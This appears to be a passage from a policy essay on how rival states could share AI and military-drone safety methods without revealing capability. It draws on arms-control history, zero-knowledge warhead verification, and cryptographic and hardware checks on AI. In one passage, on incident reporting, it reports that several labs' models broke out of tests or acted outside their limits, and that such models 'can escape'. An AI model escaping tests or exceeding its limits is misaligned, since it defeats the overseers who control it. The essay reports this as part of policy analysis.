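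An offer reveals little if the recipient already knew that the giver had the method. By the end of 2024, several Western AI companies had published safety frameworks, and 17 Chinese companies had signed commitments drawn up by a government think tank. The two sides could merge such documents without learning much about each other. Neither would get a new method, but shared definitions can still help. For example, two navies that define a safe distance the same way can predict each other's drones. It is harder to find out which unpublished methods both sides have, because a list of one's safety methods also reveals capability. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection can show two parties which entries their lists share and nothing else, but it misses a shared method unless both describe it in exactly the same words.

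A state can reveal less about its position in the race by publishing its safety methods to everyone on a fixed schedule. Suppose it promises to publish every January and does so whether it is far ahead of its rival or level with it. The rival then can't infer the gap from the fact that the state published.

The schedule hides the offer and its timing but not the content. The state also has to keep its promise in the years when it has most to hide. If a batch had no chapter on drones after several that did, the omission would be a signal, much like the gap in American fission papers around 1940. The promise is easiest to make early, before either side knows who will be ahead. Terrorists can read the batch too, so the state would have to leave out some of the most useful material.

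The giver can reveal less about its current capability by delaying release. If it releases each method two years after first using it, the recipient learns how capable the giver was two years ago. A recipient that knows the delay can add two years of progress to its estimate, so varying the delay between one and four years hides more.

Waiting also reduces safety. If the recipient's drones have a 2% chance each year of causing a serious incident, and the monitor would halve it, a two-year delay adds about two percentage points of risk. The recipient may have invented its own monitor by then. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most American technical secrets sooner or later, though it thinks a lead of even a few months could matter. Two years is a very long delay in AI, since Anthropic says a Chinese model reached the same class of hacking ability as Mythos within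 six months.

A third party could collect methods from many states and pass them on without naming the authors. This protects an author only if several contributors could have written the method. If ten states contribute but only two fly autonomous drones, the recipient has at least a 50% chance of guessing who wrote the drone monitor. The third party learns everything, so each side has to trust that it is neutral and free of spies. American intelligence reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq in the 1990s (Coe and Vaynman, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, 2019). Anonymous authors also can't answer questions, and a navy would be reckless to install code of unknown origin in a weapon.

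The giver can also answer questions about the recipient's own design, as American scientists did with French and later Russian colleagues. This hides the giver's design, but a refusal to answer can reveal a sensitive subject. Suppose the recipient thinks there is a 10% chance that a question touches on a secret, and the giver always refuses such questions. If the giver refuses only 1% of harmless questions, a refusal raises the recipient's estimate to 92%. If the giver instead refuses a fifth of harmless questions at random, a refusal raises the estimate to only 36%, but the recipient loses a fifth of the answers it could safely have been given.

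| Design | Hides the offer? | Hides the timing? | Hides the content? | Safety benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept only | No | No | Mostly | The recipient finds the settings by trial and error |
| Recipient builds its own version | No | No | Mostly, apart from the requirements | Time, and any outside check on the result |
| Methods both sides already have | Little to hide | Little to hide | Little to hide | Neither side gets anything new |
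| Fixed public schedule | Yes, while the state keeps to it | Yes | No | Methods too sensitive for the public |
| Delay | No | Partly | No, but the content is old | Accidents during the wait |
| Third party | Yes, if several members could be the author | Partly | No, but it is hard to attribute | Follow-up questions, and trust in the code |
| Answers about the recipient's design | No | No | Mostly | Help with anything the recipient won't show |

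A giver can combine these designs, for example by publishing only concepts, every January, at least a year after first using them. This would reveal very little, but it would also give the recipient's engineers little that they couldn't find in a textbook.

### Which subjects are safest to work on together?

Bucknall and colleagues ask which subjects rivals can work on together with the least risk. They assess four areas of research against four risks. The areas are verification mechanisms (procedures for checking claims about an AI system or the computers it runs on), protocols (written procedures and best practices), infrastructure (shared tools and computers), and evaluations (tests of what a model can do).

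| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives the rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable, if both sides already know the claims they check | Possible, since inspectors see hardware and security systems | Hidden backdoors that fake compliance |
| Protocols | No, because they write down existing knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable | No direct way, though states may bend standards in their favour |
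| Infrastructure | Possible, because general tools also speed up other research | Less likely to go unnoticed on a shared system | Possible, if it builds on national systems | Backdoors and misuse of shared computers |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Yes, if they include ways of drawing out a model's full ability | Yes, for subjects such as cyberattacks | Possible in joint tests, which need special access |

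Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the less challenging areas. Protocols score well in every column of the table because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification carries two real risks, so the case for it is less obvious from the table and depends on how narrow a check can be. For example, a method for confirming how much computing power a training run used probably won't help anyone train a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this kind of check with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states fly over each other's territory with certified sensors whose resolution they have agreed in advance. They also suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide.

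Their ranking is a judgement about four broad risks, and it might change if the main concern were what a rival can infer about the capability gap. Protocols would still rank high and evaluations would still rank low. General testing software, which they class as infrastructure, would move up because it reveals almost nothing about its owner's models. Shared computers would move down, since each side could watch the other's progress on them. Where verification ranked would depend on the claim being verified, because a state that proves something about its best model also reveals that the model exists.

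RAND's commentary instead draws the line between technical and non-technical subjects, because technical help can also improve capabilities. An evaluation of whether a model can assist with cyberattacks can also be used to train one to do so. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers who are short of chips. RAND therefore prefers subjects such as risk-management frameworks, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and incident reporting. It would presumably be warier than Bucknall and colleagues of joint research on verification, which is highly technical.

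RAND thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it. It meant lessons about running a reporting scheme, which reveal little. The reports themselves could reveal much more, as might alerts on the incident channel, though this matters less once each country knows that the other's models can escape. Dylan Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese laboratory Moonshot that broke out of tests or acted outside their limits in the summer of 2026.

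### Proving a fact without showing the secret

Sometimes a rival needs reassurance more than it needs a method. Each navy in the drone example would be safer if it knew that the other's drones carried a working monitor, even if it never saw the code. Similarly, nuclear inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but its owner can't let them see how it is built.

The older solution is an information barrier. A machine measures the warhead, analyses the data by itself and shows only a green or red light. Because the machine holds secret data, the warhead's owner (the host) has to be sure that it doesn't leak them. The inspector also has to be sure that the host hasn't rigged the light.

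Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), proposed never recording the secret data. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their illustration, Alice has two bags with, say, 30 marbles in each, and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without revealing the number.

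1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. She pours the same large number of marbles into both buckets of a pair, and picks a new random number for each pair.
2. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles. If both buckets match in all nine, he can be fairly confident that the tenth pair matches too.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair.
4. Bob counts again. If he finds 70,412 marbles in both buckets, the bags held the same number, but he can't tell whether that was 30 or 300.

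If Alice had rigged one pair to disguise unequal bags, there is a one in ten chance that Bob would have left that pair until last. He can ask to repeat the procedure until he is satisfied. His beliefs about the number of marbles in a bag remain practically unchanged.

For warheads, neutrons replace the marbles. The three supported the idea with calculations in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, published in Nature in 2014. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then tried it on metal cubes in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Their detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes the detectors to make a negative of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. When the beam passes through an identical warhead, the image and the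 negative add up to the same count everywhere, which is the count the detectors would record with nothing in the beam.

Suppose a detector would show 1,200 bubbles with no object in front of it. By Philippe and colleagues' figures, a two-inch steel cube lets through about 31% of the neutrons, enough for 376 bubbles, so the host preloads 824 to bring the total to 1,200. If the host swaps in an aluminium cube, which lets through about 53%, the total rises to about 1,463. The excess of 263 is well above the random variation of about 35. In the experiment, the researchers could confirm a matching pattern of cubes and detect altered patterns.

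A dishonest host could make a negative of a fake warhead and hope that the inspector pairs it with the fake. The inspector guards against this by choosing at random which negative goes with which object. With one reference warhead and one suspect, the host escapes detection half the time in a single round. Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95% after five rounds. Philippe and colleagues calculate that with ten objects and an instrument that misses 10% of mismatches, the host would escape detection 19% of the time in one round.

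The method needs at least one warhead that the inspector already believes is genuine, perhaps one taken from a deployed missile that the inspector chooses. It also protects the secret only if the host is honest, because a mismatch leaves part of the image visible. That risk may discourage cheating, but a careless host could reveal a secret by accident.

In the drone example, a zero-knowledge check could hide how the monitor works, but the giver would still have to admit that it had drones that needed one. Such checks can't replace sharing methods, because the inspector learns nothing about the design and the recipient therefore couldn't copy it. They would be more useful later, if the recipient had built its own monitor and wanted to prove that the monitor was installed.

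### Checks on AI systems by 2026

Cryptographers can already do something similar for AI models, on a limited scale. A company can prove that a specific secret model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this use of zero-knowledge proofs as still emerging. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (October 2026) explores how to check an AI's conclusion about confidential material, such as medical records, without seeing the material. Ideally the check would also be much shorter than the original work, but earlier results limit how short it can be when the computation relies on an outside source of answers.

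Another approach relies on chips that keep data secret even from the computer's owner and can confirm which program they are running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Nvidia's H100 as the most relevant example because the protection is on the AI chip itself. As of April 2026, such protection was better suited to small checks on single chips than to a whole frontier training run, which uses many thousands of chips.

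A state could also record what goes in and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains a schematic design for a device that taps the network cables and keeps evidence for later checks. It doesn't address computers that a state hasn't declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes checks that preserve secrecy as unusually promising but nascent, and warns that the people trying to defeat them may be extremely capable.

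All of this work is easier to apply to data centres than to weapons. A data centre is large and stays where it is, while a navy can load new software onto a drone soon after an inspection. Even a perfect proof covers only the software the inspector asked about.

### Transparency against security

Arms control negotiators have struggled with the same problem for a century. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. Coe and Vaynman argue that this problem is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit weapons, even though both sides would save money. If an inspector has to visit at least six bases a year to be confident that the host isn't cheating, but the host can safely open only four, they can't reach an agreement.

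They find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections. In the 1980s the Americans demanded inspections anywhere at any time to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. The 1987 treaty succeeded partly because the Americans had devised a sensor for a missile factory. It showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

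Whether such a compromise exists depends on what other secrets are kept in the same place. A reactor that makes nuclear fuel may contain few military secrets, but a base where engineers test explosives contains many. Military AI looks more like the base. The drone's monitor is only useful if it is connected to the software that chooses targets, so an engineer checking whether it works will need to see both.

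Coe and Vaynman worry mostly about the exposure of weak points, and their model leaves out what a rival might do on learning that it is behind. The trade-off they describe doesn't always prevent agreement. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals uncertain enough to accept agreements they would otherwise avoid, sometimes with intensive verification.

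### What the engineers know but haven't written down

Every design faces the central difficulty that Ding found in the nuclear exchanges, which is that advanced methods depend on tacit knowledge that people acquire through practice. The giver's engineers may have learned over hundreds of flights that the monitor gives false alarms in heavy rain, and which of its readings to ignore. They could teach this to the recipient's engineers by working with them for a year. But the people who know why certain readings should be ignored also know the most about the drone, and over a year they could accidentally reveal a good deal about it.

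The designs in the table therefore work best for simple methods. Recipients learn to use complicated methods through contact with the giver, which these designs reduce.

RAND suggests starting early with harmless subjects, so that specialists know each other before they need to discuss anything sensitive. It thinks even meetings that only restate areas of agreement can help. This seems sensible, though engineers may still not be allowed to discuss code after years of discussing risk frameworks. Such relationships can also weaken. In 2016 the United States and China jointly opened the nuclear security centre where NTI held its unofficial meeting in July 2026, but official contacts have lapsed.

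AI may make tacit knowledge less of an obstacle. If the recipient has agents like Anthropic's automated researchers, they may be able to write a decent monitor from just a concept, and the giver could share much less. But Anthropic's agents could test their ideas quickly on a computer, and learning how a drone behaves in heavy rain takes longer.

### Revealing capability on purpose

Sometimes the giver should reveal more, although the discussion so far has assumed that it should reveal as little as possible. In the two-team race model, openness makes some races safer, including those in which the gap is wide and both sides learn of it.

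Disclosure can help even in a close race if the rival overestimates the giver. In the earlier example of that mistake, the giver would cut the disaster risk from 90% to 60% by convincing the rival of its true capability. The risk would have been lower still if the rival had never heard anything, but the giver can't undo a rumour once it has spread.

A government might therefore use a safety offer to show honestly how capable it is. It could present the monitor, its flight records and a demonstration to show the rival that it has no chance of catching up or that its fears are exaggerated. There is little historical evidence that this works, and the Soviet gamble in Cuba is evidence against it. Coe and Vaynman also cite research showing that a state may hide its strength, even at the risk of war, because an opponent that knows about it can prepare.

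Revealing weakness is even harder. In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Britain had promised to defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise. A state that is behind might calm a race by admitting it, but it may have allies who depend on its looking strong.

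### Would the rival believe it?

A state can prove that it has a capability by using it in front of witnesses, but proving that it has nothing better is much harder. If the giver flies an ordinary drone for the recipient's officers, they can conclude that the giver has at least that drone, but they may suspect that it is hiding a better one.

Iraq is the clearest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. American intelligence analysts understandably didn't believe this. Iraq had hidden most of a nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and some of its other secrets had come out only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The analysts therefore took the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment.

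Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq refused to open everything to inspectors because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that ran both his bodyguards and the concealment of weapons. American officials took the refusal as further proof of guilt. Investigators established the truth at modest cost, but only after the invasion gave them access to the whole country.

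The same asymmetry limits cryptography. A laboratory might one day use it to prove that a secret model scores at least 90% on some test without revealing anything else about the model. It couldn't use it to prove that it had no stronger model, because it chooses which model to present and the rival can't check computers it doesn't know about. To prove that, the laboratory would have to allow the kind of access that Iraq refused.

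This is a problem for the case for deliberate disclosure. To correct an overestimate, the giver must prove that it has nothing better. Calming a race with a wide gap also requires the leader to know that the laggard is far behind, so the laggard would have to prove its weakness to the rival that could most easily exploit it. A giver can most easily prove that it is strong, but in a close race that claim is the most likely to make the recipient cut back on its own safety.
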